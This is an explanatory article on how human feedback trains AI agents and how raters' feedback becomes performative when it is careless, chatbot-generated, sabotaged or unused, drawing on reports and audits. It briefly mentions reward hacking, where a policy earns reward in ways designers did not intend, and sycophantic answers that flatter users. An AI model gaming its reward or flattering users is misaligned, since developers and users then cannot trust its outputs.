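# Does human feedback still steer AI agents when it is given or collected for show?

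## How people's feedback trains AI agents, and what makes it performative

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and that works through a task in many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. The model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further, in rounds called post-training, and several of these rounds use people's judgements about which outputs are better. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which drew wide attention when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

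People sometimes give this feedback without really judging, and organisations sometimes collect it and do nothing with it. The effect on the model depends on how a person's judgement reaches the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### From a judgement to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the standard training recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained in 2022. The developers first trained a text predictor on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, so that it would answer questions instead of continuing them. They then used people's comparisons of responses.

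The model receives a prompt and writes two answers. A rater, someone a company pays to compare, score or correct outputs, picks the better one, and the record of that choice is a preference label. Raters often also mark how much better the answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers have usually reduced this rating to "A beat B" before training on it. The label is only relative, so if both answers are wrong, the rater still picks the less bad one.

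Next the developers train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. They fit it to the labels with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the probability that a judge would prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would change nothing. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. A label that contradicts the current rewards has more effect than one that agrees with them. If the reward model puts the rater's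 choice two points behind, the label has about seven times as much effect on the difference as it would if that choice were two points ahead.

Lambert explains that the formula assumes every answer has some underlying strength and that preferences are noisy reflections of it. It has no term for a rater who did not read the answers, so it gives a label from a bored click the same weight as one from careful reading.

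In the last stage the model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting point. In symbols, they look for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

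where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to home; a small one lets it chase reward. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Push a policy hard enough against a stand-in and it may learn reward hacking, that is, earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

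Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on labelled pairs of answers, without a reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but replaces the reward with $\beta$ times the change in an answer's log-probability from the starting model.

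When training uses a reward model, raters never see most of the answers that earn reward. They judge a sample, the reward model generalises from their judgments to score other answers, and the policy learns from those scores. A habit among raters can therefore influence far more answers than the ones they compared.

### Feedback on agents in 2026

A person can compare two paragraphs of text quickly but needs far longer to judge an agent's output, which may be a rewritten codebase or a research report based on a series of searches. Developers have responded by splitting the judging between people, programs and other models.

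When a program can check the result, AI companies use a verifiable reward, such as whether code passes its tests. Much professional work can't be checked this way. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", points out that nobody has an objective test for a good financial analysis or good advertising copy. AI companies have spent billions of dollars trying to create one by having professionals write down what counts as good work.

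The usual form for such a standard is a rubric. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define it as a set of criteria for a given prompt, each with a weight. The reward for an output $y$ on prompt $x$ is then the weighted sum

$$r(x, y) = \sum_k w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

in which $s$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. Suppose the rubric for an agent that plans trips puts a weight of 5 on keeping to the budget, 3 on checking the visa rules and 1 on a readable itinerary. A plan that is cheap and readable but ignores visas earns 6 out of 9. Whoever chose the 5, the 3 and the 1 has made a judgement, and it will apply to every trip the agent plans under that rubric during training.

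Rubrics can also cover the steps an agent takes. For *ARISE-RL* (2026), six experts in travel planning and academic research wrote criteria, following a handbook that required each criterion to be a single assertion with an explicit condition for passing. Some criteria named the tools the agent should call. People rarely do the scoring. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a language model scores each report on one criterion at a time, using whole numbers from 0 to 4.

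This division of labour has created a market for written expertise. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that one broker, the start-up Mercor, pays its 30,000 contractors a total of more than US$4 million a day. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes lawyers, coders, investment bankers and journalists working through such brokers, some for $150 an hour or more. The work can also be fairly ordinary. Mercor's job listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour for writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials. 凤凰网 describes a Mercor project with several hundred workers. Each task took hours and involved inventing a request that a chatbot user might make, writing an ideal answer, and listing in detail what made it ideal.

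Users also give feedback, often without meaning to. A chatbot user may press thumbs up or thumbs down, a signal OpenAI used in training its GPT-4o model in 2025. A reviewer, meaning a person who approves, rejects or edits an agent's work while using it, provides more signals. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, the maker of a code editor, turns users' responses into reward for its coding model. The company tracks whether an agent's edit persists in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, and it can ship a retrained model as often as every five hours. Signals that developers infer from behaviour in this way are called implicit feedback. They are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches of them to make progress. For example, an edit may persist because a programmer checked it and liked it, or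 because nobody opened the file.

A user's approval can change how an agent behaves without retraining. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a user redirects a coding agent partway through a web design task and accepts the result. The system compares the work before and after the redirection and writes itself a reusable instruction to ask about design styles before building when the look of a site is still undecided. It would have written the same instruction if the user had accepted the redesign without looking at it. *TellOnce* (2026) stores users' corrections as rules, together with automatic checks that can block a prohibited action, without changing the model's weights.

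Language models now supply many of the labels that people used to provide, at far lower cost. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI labels are consistent but have biases that training passes on. Some pipelines send the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to a model. The leading laboratories have not made public how they divide the work.

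People still decide what deserves reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that even in mathematics, where a program can confirm the answer, checking does not settle how much to reward correctness relative to style or length. People also write the general principles, often called a constitution, from which a model can derive rubrics for single tasks, and they tighten the rubrics that models draft. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for agents, compared rubrics from three AI systems with a version that people had revised, on 200 training cases. The scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the human-revised version was generally stricter, which suggests that the people were mostly catching criteria that were too lenient or too vague. This work requires fewer human judgements than the early recipe did, but each has a wider effect, because a careless criterion distorts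 the scores of every attempt the agent makes at the task, while a careless preference label spoils only one comparison.

### Performative feedback

Feedback is substantive when it reports a judgement that the person actually formed about the output and that judgement is used in training or a release decision. It is performative when someone gives or collects it to meet a requirement and the judgement is either never formed or never used. For example, a rater with a quota may click through a batch without forming any judgement, or a company may survey its testers because its launch checklist requires it and then ship the model whatever they answer.

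Five forms cover most cases.

| Form | Everyday example | What the feedback tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A tired rater clicks left or right without reading, and the software shuffles the sides | Chance |
| Patterned | A rater in a hurry always picks the longer answer | A surface feature |
| Echoed | A rater pastes both answers into a chatbot and submits its choice | Another model's opinion |
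| Deliberately wrong | A copywriter who resents the project marks the worse slogan as the better one | The rater's judgement, reversed |
| Unused | A customer writes a careful complaint in a feedback box that nobody reads | The customer's judgement, which goes no further |

Echoed feedback is common enough that data companies have dismissed contractors for it. Unused feedback is easy to overlook, because the people who give it may have worked hard. Lambert, describing how laboratories buy preference data, expects buyers to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. He thinks it likely that millions of dollars' worth of labels never reach a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of doing business. The people giving feedback usually cannot tell whether it is used. On the Mercor project with the ideal answers, managers called the buyer only "the client" and did not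 say what the work was for.

Two of the forms are borderline cases. The resentful copywriter has formed a sound judgement, but the feedback counts as performative because the judgement that reaches training is the opposite of the one the copywriter holds. Patterned error is harder to place. Long answers, familiar formatting and agreement with the user's stated beliefs are known to sway even conscientious raters. Someone who reads both answers closely and is still swayed by the longer one has made a biased judgement. That feedback is flawed but not performative, though it could not be distinguished from performative feedback by the labels alone.

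Raters can also disagree honestly. Two people can read the same pair of answers with care and choose differently because one wants a brisk reply and the other a kind one, or because they understand the question differently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the word "helpful", which one rater takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All of these views belong in the data, though the different readings of "helpful" also call for clearer instructions. But disagreement and carelessness can produce identical data. If a hundred raters split evenly over a pair of answers, the Bradley–Terry formula fits a reward difference of zero, whether fifty people sincerely preferred each answer or all hundred tossed a coin. Showing the same pair to the same people again would help to separate the cases,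 since considered views are more likely than coin tosses to come out the same way twice.

The test for all of this feedback is whether the model would have come out differently if the raters had judged differently. Suppose every rater on a project always picks the longer answer. Their labels will make the model long-winded, but they would have picked the same answers and produced the same model even if they had held quite different opinions about the content. Their clicks steer the model without their judgement having any effect. With echoed feedback, the chatbot that the raters consulted steers the model. Deliberately wrong feedback does make the model depend on what people think, but in reverse, so the test has to cover the direction of the effect as well as whether there is one. It also has to treat raters as a group, because one careful person among thousands will rarely make a visible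 difference to a model.

Nobody is likely to train a leading model twice to isolate the effect of feedback, but smaller studies can come close. *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback* (2026) starts with AI-generated websites and critiques of their usability. A coding agent revised each site to address the critique. The researchers then rebuilt the record of how the original model had produced the site, incorporating the revisions, and used it as training material. To compare four sources of critiques, they kept the revising model, its prompt and the preparation of the source code the same and changed only the critiques. Differences between the revised sites, beyond the agent's run-to-run variation, therefore come from the feedback.

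Researchers give three broad answers to whether people still steer the model when much of their feedback is performative. One is that they do, because careless labels with no consistent bias cancel out over many comparisons and the careful ones still determine what the model learns. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* similarly argues that post-training is robust to the erroneous rewards that imperfect automatic graders give.

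Another answer, from Ghafouri and colleagues, is that much of what raters record is not a preference, especially on questions of value. They argue that the errors tend in one direction, so training on the ratings skews the model. They accept that ratings work reasonably well where one answer is clearly better.

The remaining view is that how well people judge depends on their pay, their time and the interface they use, and that poor judgment can be fixed. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists attempts to fix it, including choosing raters more actively, giving them more detailed rules and building interfaces that are easier to use.

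## Reports from workplaces where feedback is given for show

In September 2026 the news site 404 Media published two investigations into the contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers for OpenAI. The reporting draws on internal documents and a handful of interviews, and describes how raters do this work and how some avoid it.

### Rating ChatGPT with a chatbot's help

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads the user's prompt, and summarises what the user seems to want. The contractor then rates and critiques a set of answers from ChatGPT. According to one instruction guide, an excellent answer is helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors also check for sycophancy and answers in which ChatGPT presents itself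 as a person.

These ratings are useful only to the extent that raters read what they are rating. Having to write a summary makes it harder to skip the reading, but a rater can have a chatbot write the summary. If the rater hands over the whole task, the rating is one chatbot's judgment of whether another has flattered the user.

Some raters on OpenAI projects use AI to do their work. For a second article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on projects that can include more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document. Two of the three said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One contractor called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Someone who admitted using AI also shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity"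 of their work.

Other contractors are assigned to catch them. These checkers look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI writing, such as too many dashes, and work submitted very quickly. They are not allowed to use GPTZero or any other AI detector, which their instructions describe as unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. They also can't tell a rater what made them suspicious, because the rater would then know what to hide. Contractors post doubtful examples in Slack channels and ask whether they are AI, and one told Cox that the answer is usually yes.

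Most of these signs appear only in written critiques. A rater who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then clicks on it leaves no sign except speed, which the rater can hide by waiting a few minutes. An honest rater who works fast and likes dashes may be wrongly suspected. Even a full count of dismissals would therefore be a poor measure of how much feedback is echoed, and neither OpenAI nor its suppliers have published one. The figure of ten thousand is the size of the whole workforce, not the number of raters who cheat.

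Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detection, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Mercor did not address the ratings these people had already submitted, which could still train a model after their removal.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, gave bad ratings without using a chatbot. This person either gave the task "zero attention" and chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output to sabotage the training. Picking the worst output does much more damage, because reversed labels count against the better output, while random labels favor neither on average. The contractor doubted that either habit made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. Interviews with raters cannot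 settle whether the contractor was right, because raters do not see how their labels are used.

Researchers have measured AI use more systematically on crowdwork platforms, where people do small tasks for small payments. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. From keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. In a follow-up study on a similar task, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that around 30% did so when given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use it and making it harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that share by about half. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that about a third of participants on the survey platform Prolific said they had used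 a language model to help answer open-ended questions.

These studies all concern writing, where a chatbot saves the most effort, and the 2023 estimates predate much better models. None measured how often people let a chatbot choose between two answers. The follow-up study is still relevant to OpenAI's contractors because it suggests that a ban reduces AI use without ending it.

### Time limits, metrics and pay

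Many raters work for less money and under more pressure than the experts Mercor advertises for. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* is a joint report by the Alphabet Workers Union, the Communications Workers of America, to which that union belongs, and the advocacy group TechEquity (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025). It draws on a survey of 160 US data workers, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. The researchers tested the questionnaire on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and workers' own networks. People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey, so its percentages describe the respondents and not raters in general. Some respondents also moderate content or rate search results, and their judgements may never train a language model.

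Of those surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of them felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately. A third said they frequently skipped or escalated tasks for this reason. An interviewee at the vendor Telus described reviewing YouTube videos that could last three hours and being paid for five minutes on each. A former worker on the platform Outlier had five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write comments. On some of the platform's projects, a task expired and paid nothing if the worker exceeded its maximum time.

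The standards were also hard to understand. Only 14% of respondents said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear. Vendors had suspended 31% of respondents at some point, mostly without pay. Another interviewee, a business expert, said that someone without that expertise had marked their answer down. Managers avoided the work of an appeal by advising workers to raise their average by doing more good work.

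In one case the instructions themselves seem to have lowered the standard. Google had encouraged its raters to skip specialised material if they lacked the "critical expertise" to approve it. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that in late 2024 Google began encouraging them to rate the parts they did understand. A rater following this guidance might judge the grammar and layout of an answer about kidney disease but not the medicine. The feedback is not simply for show, because the rater has formed a judgement, but someone who saw only the score could not tell how little of the answer it covers.

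These accounts of specific rules are stronger evidence than the percentages, because workers at different vendors describe similar time limits and penalties for exceeding them.

### Why a sensible worker might go through the motions

The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour, so a task estimated to take five minutes pays $1.25. A rater who is paid only for the estimated time but needs ten minutes to read the answers properly still gets $1.25, or $7.50 an hour. The vendor can see how long the rater takes but not whether they read the answers properly. Test questions and accuracy bonuses change this calculation somewhat where vendors use them.

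In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Li and Sun (2026) model how AI can make careful work more expensive for an employer who cannot write effort into a contract. AI makes work at every level of effort easier, but it helps most with merely satisfactory work. An employer who wants more than that must offer a stronger incentive, and may prefer a low-paid job done passably even when the better job would create more value overall. The model is about jobs in general, but it fits rating well, since a chatbot can produce a passable critique in seconds and a checker may not be able to tell that a chatbot wrote it.

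Workers also have motives other than money. The contractor with the termination letter told Cox they wanted "a little boost" and found no joy in the work. In the union survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own.

In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) tested whether learning that employers can train AI on records of employees' work changes what people are willing to contribute. They showed 1,039 employed US workers one of two videos about what AI can do at work, only one of which explained this kind of training. People who saw that version were more likely to say that they would refuse extra monitoring and withhold documentation. According to Harvard D3, a Harvard institute that summarised the study, 41% of them also refused to share their past survey data for a $10 bonus, compared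 with 25% of those who saw the other video.

Most of these answers only describe what people intend to do, and withholding information is not the same as giving false ratings. But the experiment shows that people contribute less when they know what their contribution is for. In the theoretical part of the paper, workers who don't know what their contribution is for keep supplying everything.

Some workers do the opposite and pretend to use AI. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) describes a survey in which 13% admitted to appearing to use an AI tool while doing the task by hand. A software vendor ran the survey, so the figure needs caution. But if the habit is at all common, usage records will overstate workers' interest in these tools and mislead developers who treat the records as implicit feedback.

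### A model of training one's replacement

In *Training Your Replacement*, Gans and Landry (2026) ask what an employer has to pay someone whose work teaches an AI system to take over the job. In their model, the firm first offers a constant wage, and the worker then chooses to shirk, cooperate or obstruct. Shirking takes no effort and produces nothing. Cooperating takes effort, produces output and lets the system learn. Obstructing also produces output but gives the system nothing to learn from, as when a technician repairs a fault without recording how they found it.

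The worker's rent, $V$, is how much better off they are with the job than without it. Suppose first that there is no AI system. Effort costs the worker $c$ a month, and the firm catches and dismisses shirkers at a rate of $\lambda$ a month. Shirking saves $c$ but carries an expected loss of $\lambda V$, so the worker makes the effort only if $\lambda V \ge c$. The firm must therefore make the job worth at least

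$$V = \frac{c}{\lambda}$$

Now add an AI system that completes its training at a rate of $\mu$ a month, provided the worker cooperates. Completion ends the job. Cooperation now costs $c$ in effort plus an expected loss of $\mu V$, while a shirker avoids both, because the system learns nothing from someone who isn't working. The condition becomes $\lambda V \ge c + \mu V$, and as long as $\mu$ is smaller than $\lambda$ the rent rises to

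$$V = \frac{c}{\lambda - \mu}$$

Suppose effort costs $1,000 a month, the firm takes two months on average to catch a shirker ($\lambda = 0.5$), and training takes ten months on average ($\mu = 0.1$). The job must then be worth $2,500 to the worker, up from $2,000 without AI. If the worker discounts the future at 1% a month, the required wage rises from $1,020 to $1,275 a month. The worker gains from training a replacement, and the firm gets a system that can do the job.

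That holds only if the firm still hires. When training is fast, the firm may not be willing to pay the required wage. It then employs nobody, and the job disappears even though no AI learned it. When training is slow, the firm may create a job that pays more than the worker produces, because the worker is also building an asset.

In the model, the threat of obstruction can limit how fast a firm trains the system, even though no worker obstructs in equilibrium. A worker who obstructs training saves no effort but avoids being replaced, at the risk of dismissal if the firm notices. Cooperating is better for the worker only if the firm would catch obstruction at least as quickly as the system learns. If the firm needs twenty months on average to notice, a ten-month training programme gives the worker a reason to obstruct, so the firm must slow the training down or monitor the worker more closely.

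A bonus on completion removes the worker's reason to obstruct at any speed. If the firm pays the worker $2,000 when training ends, which is the job's value without AI, completion no longer costs the worker anything, and the wage can go back to $1,020. But the worker has to believe the promise, and once the system works, the firm gains by denying that this worker's cooperation completed it.

The model fits an employee who knows things few others do. It fits one of ten thousand raters on a project much less well, because one person's cooperation hardly affects when the training ends. Fear of replacement then gives the rater little reason to cooperate or to obstruct, and boredom and time pressure probably matter more. A contractor on $15 an hour whose project may stop next week also has little to lose from dismissal, so the threat of it is weak. Obstruction in the model only withholds information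 from the system, but the contractor who picked the worst output supplied false information, which is not among Gans and Landry's three options.

### Compulsory recording at Meta

Gans and Landry open their paper with Meta, which in April 2026 began recording how its US employees used their work computers. The Model Capability Initiative logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on certain work applications and websites and took periodic screenshots. Meta wanted the data to train agents that operate software. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) cites a launch memo, obtained by Reuters, in which Meta told staff they could help the models "simply by doing their daily work". Participation was compulsory at first. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer,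 said there was "no option to opt out".

Within days Meta also announced it would cut about a tenth of its workforce. More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the recording. In June the company let staff pause it for up to 30 minutes at a time, and Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* adds that they could ask to leave the programme. On 22 June Meta suspended the programme after finding that more employees than intended could access some of the recorded data.

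Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data* (2026) links the suspension to the protests as well as the leak. Turner reports for the technology site DIGIT that Meta halted the recording while it investigated how it had stored and protected the data. The programme was still suspended on 11 September, according to the timeline in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), and Meta said any return would be optional.

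The recordings are not feedback in the strict sense, since nobody asked the employees to judge an output. They show what happens when an employer requires employees to contribute to training, and here the employees resisted openly. None of these reports describes anyone faking clicks, which would be awkward because employees need the same mouse to do their work. Taking work off the record is easier. Gans and Landry cite a survey in which 91% of full-time US workers named at least one thing they could do to limit what their employer records, most often in how they communicate and document their work. It is unclear whether Meta's recordings ever trained a model. Token Runner found contradictory accounts and took no position.

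### When the organisation goes through the motions

An organisation can also ask for feedback without much caring what it contains. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued more generally that organisations adopt many procedures because outsiders regard them as proper, and that following them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the work improves. Enforcing such procedures strictly often makes the work less efficient, but an organisation that dropped them would lose legitimacy. So it keeps them on paper without making the work follow them, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. A school, for example, keeps careful records of grades and certificates but rarely inspects what happens in the classroom. Decoupling lasts because people avoid close inspection and assume in good faith that everyone is doing their job.

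Human feedback can bring legitimacy of this kind. A developer can tell customers and regulators that people reviewed its model, and a vendor can show its client a large number of completed ratings. The managers who told Outlier workers to raise their averages instead of appealing were concerned with the scores and did not address the disputed judgement. The theory best fits feedback that a company keeps collecting but does not use in its decisions. OpenAI's decision in 2025 to overrule its expert testers is closer to this pattern than anything in the 404 Media reports.

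Decoupling, which keeps a procedure separate from the real work, describes preference labels less well, because a careless label still goes into training unless somebody removes it. Ratings given for show also need an audience. OpenAI's raters work on projects with code names, and someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor reading their chats. If the ratings are for show, the audience is probably the vendor's client rather than the users.

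The checkers also count against the theory, because an organisation that wanted only the appearance of human judgement would have little reason to pay people to look for fakes. But the checkers Cox describes look at who wrote the feedback. A contractor who writes every critique unaided and deliberately picks the worst answer would show none of the signs on their list.

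## What audits of feedback data find

Raters who only click on an answer leave no writing to inspect, but an auditor can still study their clicks. If the same person scores the same answer 10 on one day and 100 on another, a developer can't learn much about the answer from either score. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such contradictions in two public datasets of ratings and explained them with ideas survey researchers have used since the 1960s.

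### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered a political question twice, months apart, gave answers close to random, seemingly because they had no opinion either time. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People give one to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change dramatically when "I don't know" is an option. A rater who must pick the better of two answers, with no option to pass, is in much the same position.

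People sometimes form an opinion while answering. Psychologists call this a constructed preference, because the person builds it from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing. One rater scored a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the one time and evasive the other.

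Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from no signal to full signal, and recommend different treatment for each type.

| Type of rating | Signal about the person's values | Typical sign | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | None | Wild swings on content that gives nobody a reason to care | Leave it out or give it little weight |
| Measurement artefact | None | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
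| Constructed preference | Partial | The score changes with the wording | Ask more carefully |
| Genuine preference | Strong | The score is stable over time and across wordings | Train on it |

An auditor can test whether a rater is consistent by repeating a question after a delay, rewording it, swapping the order of the two answers, or asking about the same value in a different case. These checks can't detect a rater who always applies an unexpected meaning of "helpful", because that rater's answers will be consistent.

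### What the repeated ratings show

One of the two datasets, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view.

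Those proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted every contradictory score for a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude. But PRISM raters score answers within conversations, so a rater who gave 100 and then 50 to a chatbot's "You're welcome" may have been scoring the investment advice that came before it. The researchers also selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the cases can't show how common non-attitudes are.

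The paper also reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56% of pairs of similar prompts. This figure is probably too high, because only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs in the paper's main count for PRISM involved the same answer as well as the same prompt. In most of the others, the rater was scoring two different answers, and raters are supposed to tell different answers apart.

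In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests. This avoids the problem because there were no answers to compare. For three pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

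Such swings do not always affect the average. In one pair, about how to find weaknesses in a commercial app, 22% of raters changed their score by more than 30 points, but the errors cancelled out and the two wordings averaged 48.2 and 49.3. The errors did not cancel out on the reactor pair, where the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Three pairs are too few to say which pattern is more common, and a single researcher decided that the wordings were equivalent.

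### Whether the inconsistency leans

The most important claim in the audit is that inconsistent raters err in one direction. To test it, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme they then calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of their scores picked at random}}$$

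A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores within a theme vary as much as scores picked at random from all their ratings. Raters with higher ratios tended to judge requests less harmful (a correlation of −0.65). The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If a developer trains on everyone's ratings, the inconsistent raters make the standard more lenient.

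These 13 points are the gap between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, although the paper's abstract describes them as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. Dropping the inconsistent half would raise the average by about half as much, because the overall average lies midway between the two halves.

The abstract also reports that filtering reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from a simulation with panels of five raters. Panels drawn from the consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms, and panels drawn from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The 18.6% seems to add the two counts together, but filtering out the inconsistent raters changes only the first 17 verdicts, or about 11%. Even 11% would matter to a developer who relies on small panels,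 though Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

It is less clear that the ratio measures inconsistency, because the requests within a theme differ. In one theme, two requests ask which household objects people use to injure themselves, but one of them adds that the user wants to avoid the risks. A rater who scores both at 95 looks more consistent than one who scores the request with the safety reason at 30 and the other at 80, although elsewhere in the paper the researchers treat the lower score for the request with the safety reason as correct. Some of the "inconsistent" raters may be judging case by case, and people who do that may well be more lenient.

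Careless raters could produce the same lean without holding lenient opinions. Someone who clicks at random on a 100-point scale averages 50, which looks lenient on items that careful raters score at 90.

### Carelessness, a hard question or a changed mind

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inattention is a simpler explanation, but doubt that it is the main one. Contradictions persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted which raters would be inconsistent, and the raters' ratios did not form separate good and bad clusters. This is evidence against the idea that a few cheats cause most of the contradictions, though everyone could still have been careless some of the time.

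Some of the inconsistency in people's feedback comes from comparisons between answers of similar quality. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. When they had at first rated one answer only slightly better, they chose the same answer in 17 of 29 comparisons (59%), not much better than chance. The researchers therefore tested their models only on comparisons where people had rated one answer much better.

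If someone rates the same item differently the second time, we can't tell from those two ratings whether they changed their mind or were guessing. A third rating would help, because someone who changed their mind should keep the new view, while someone who is guessing may well switch back.

### Disagreement between raters

Most audits compare raters with each other, which is cheaper than asking anyone to repeat work. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report agreement rates of 76% for raters whom OpenAI had selected partly for agreeing with each other, and 63% for Anthropic's. Two people tossing coins would agree 50% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer and raters made independent errors at the same rate $e$, two raters would agree with probability

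$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

so 76% agreement implies that 14% of labels are wrong, and 63% implies 24%.

Papers on feedback often state that more than 20% of preference labels are noise. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, cites four papers from 2023 for this claim. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists the same four papers in a table of noise rates, but as sources for the error rates of reward models and AI judges. These include 21–27% on summaries of Reddit posts and 35–37% for reward models that Meta trained. The table's only figure for human raters is 19–37%, from a 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The claim about human labels therefore has much less evidence from human raters behind it than the number of citations suggests.

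Disagreement is also a poor measure of carelessness, because raters can disagree and still hold steady views. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people scored the similarity of pairs of chatbot responses on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance), was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. But when the same pairs reappeared later in reverse order, every repeated score was within one point of the original. With random clicking, a repeated score would fall within that range only about half the time.

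### Filters that remove the wrong people

A buyer of feedback data who removes raters for disagreeing with the rest may lose honest minority views. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested common filters on two datasets in which earlier researchers had flagged careless participants. In one, 123 people judged whether language was harmful, and 19 of them were careless. The other was a survey of 207 online workers about their jobs, and 40 of them were careless.

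On the survey, none of the filters classified participants more accurately than simply keeping everybody. On the harmful-language data, two filters helped a little when they removed only the lowest-scoring few per cent. Removing more than about 5% moved the average answer away from that of the genuine participants, and often removed dissenters while keeping careless participants.

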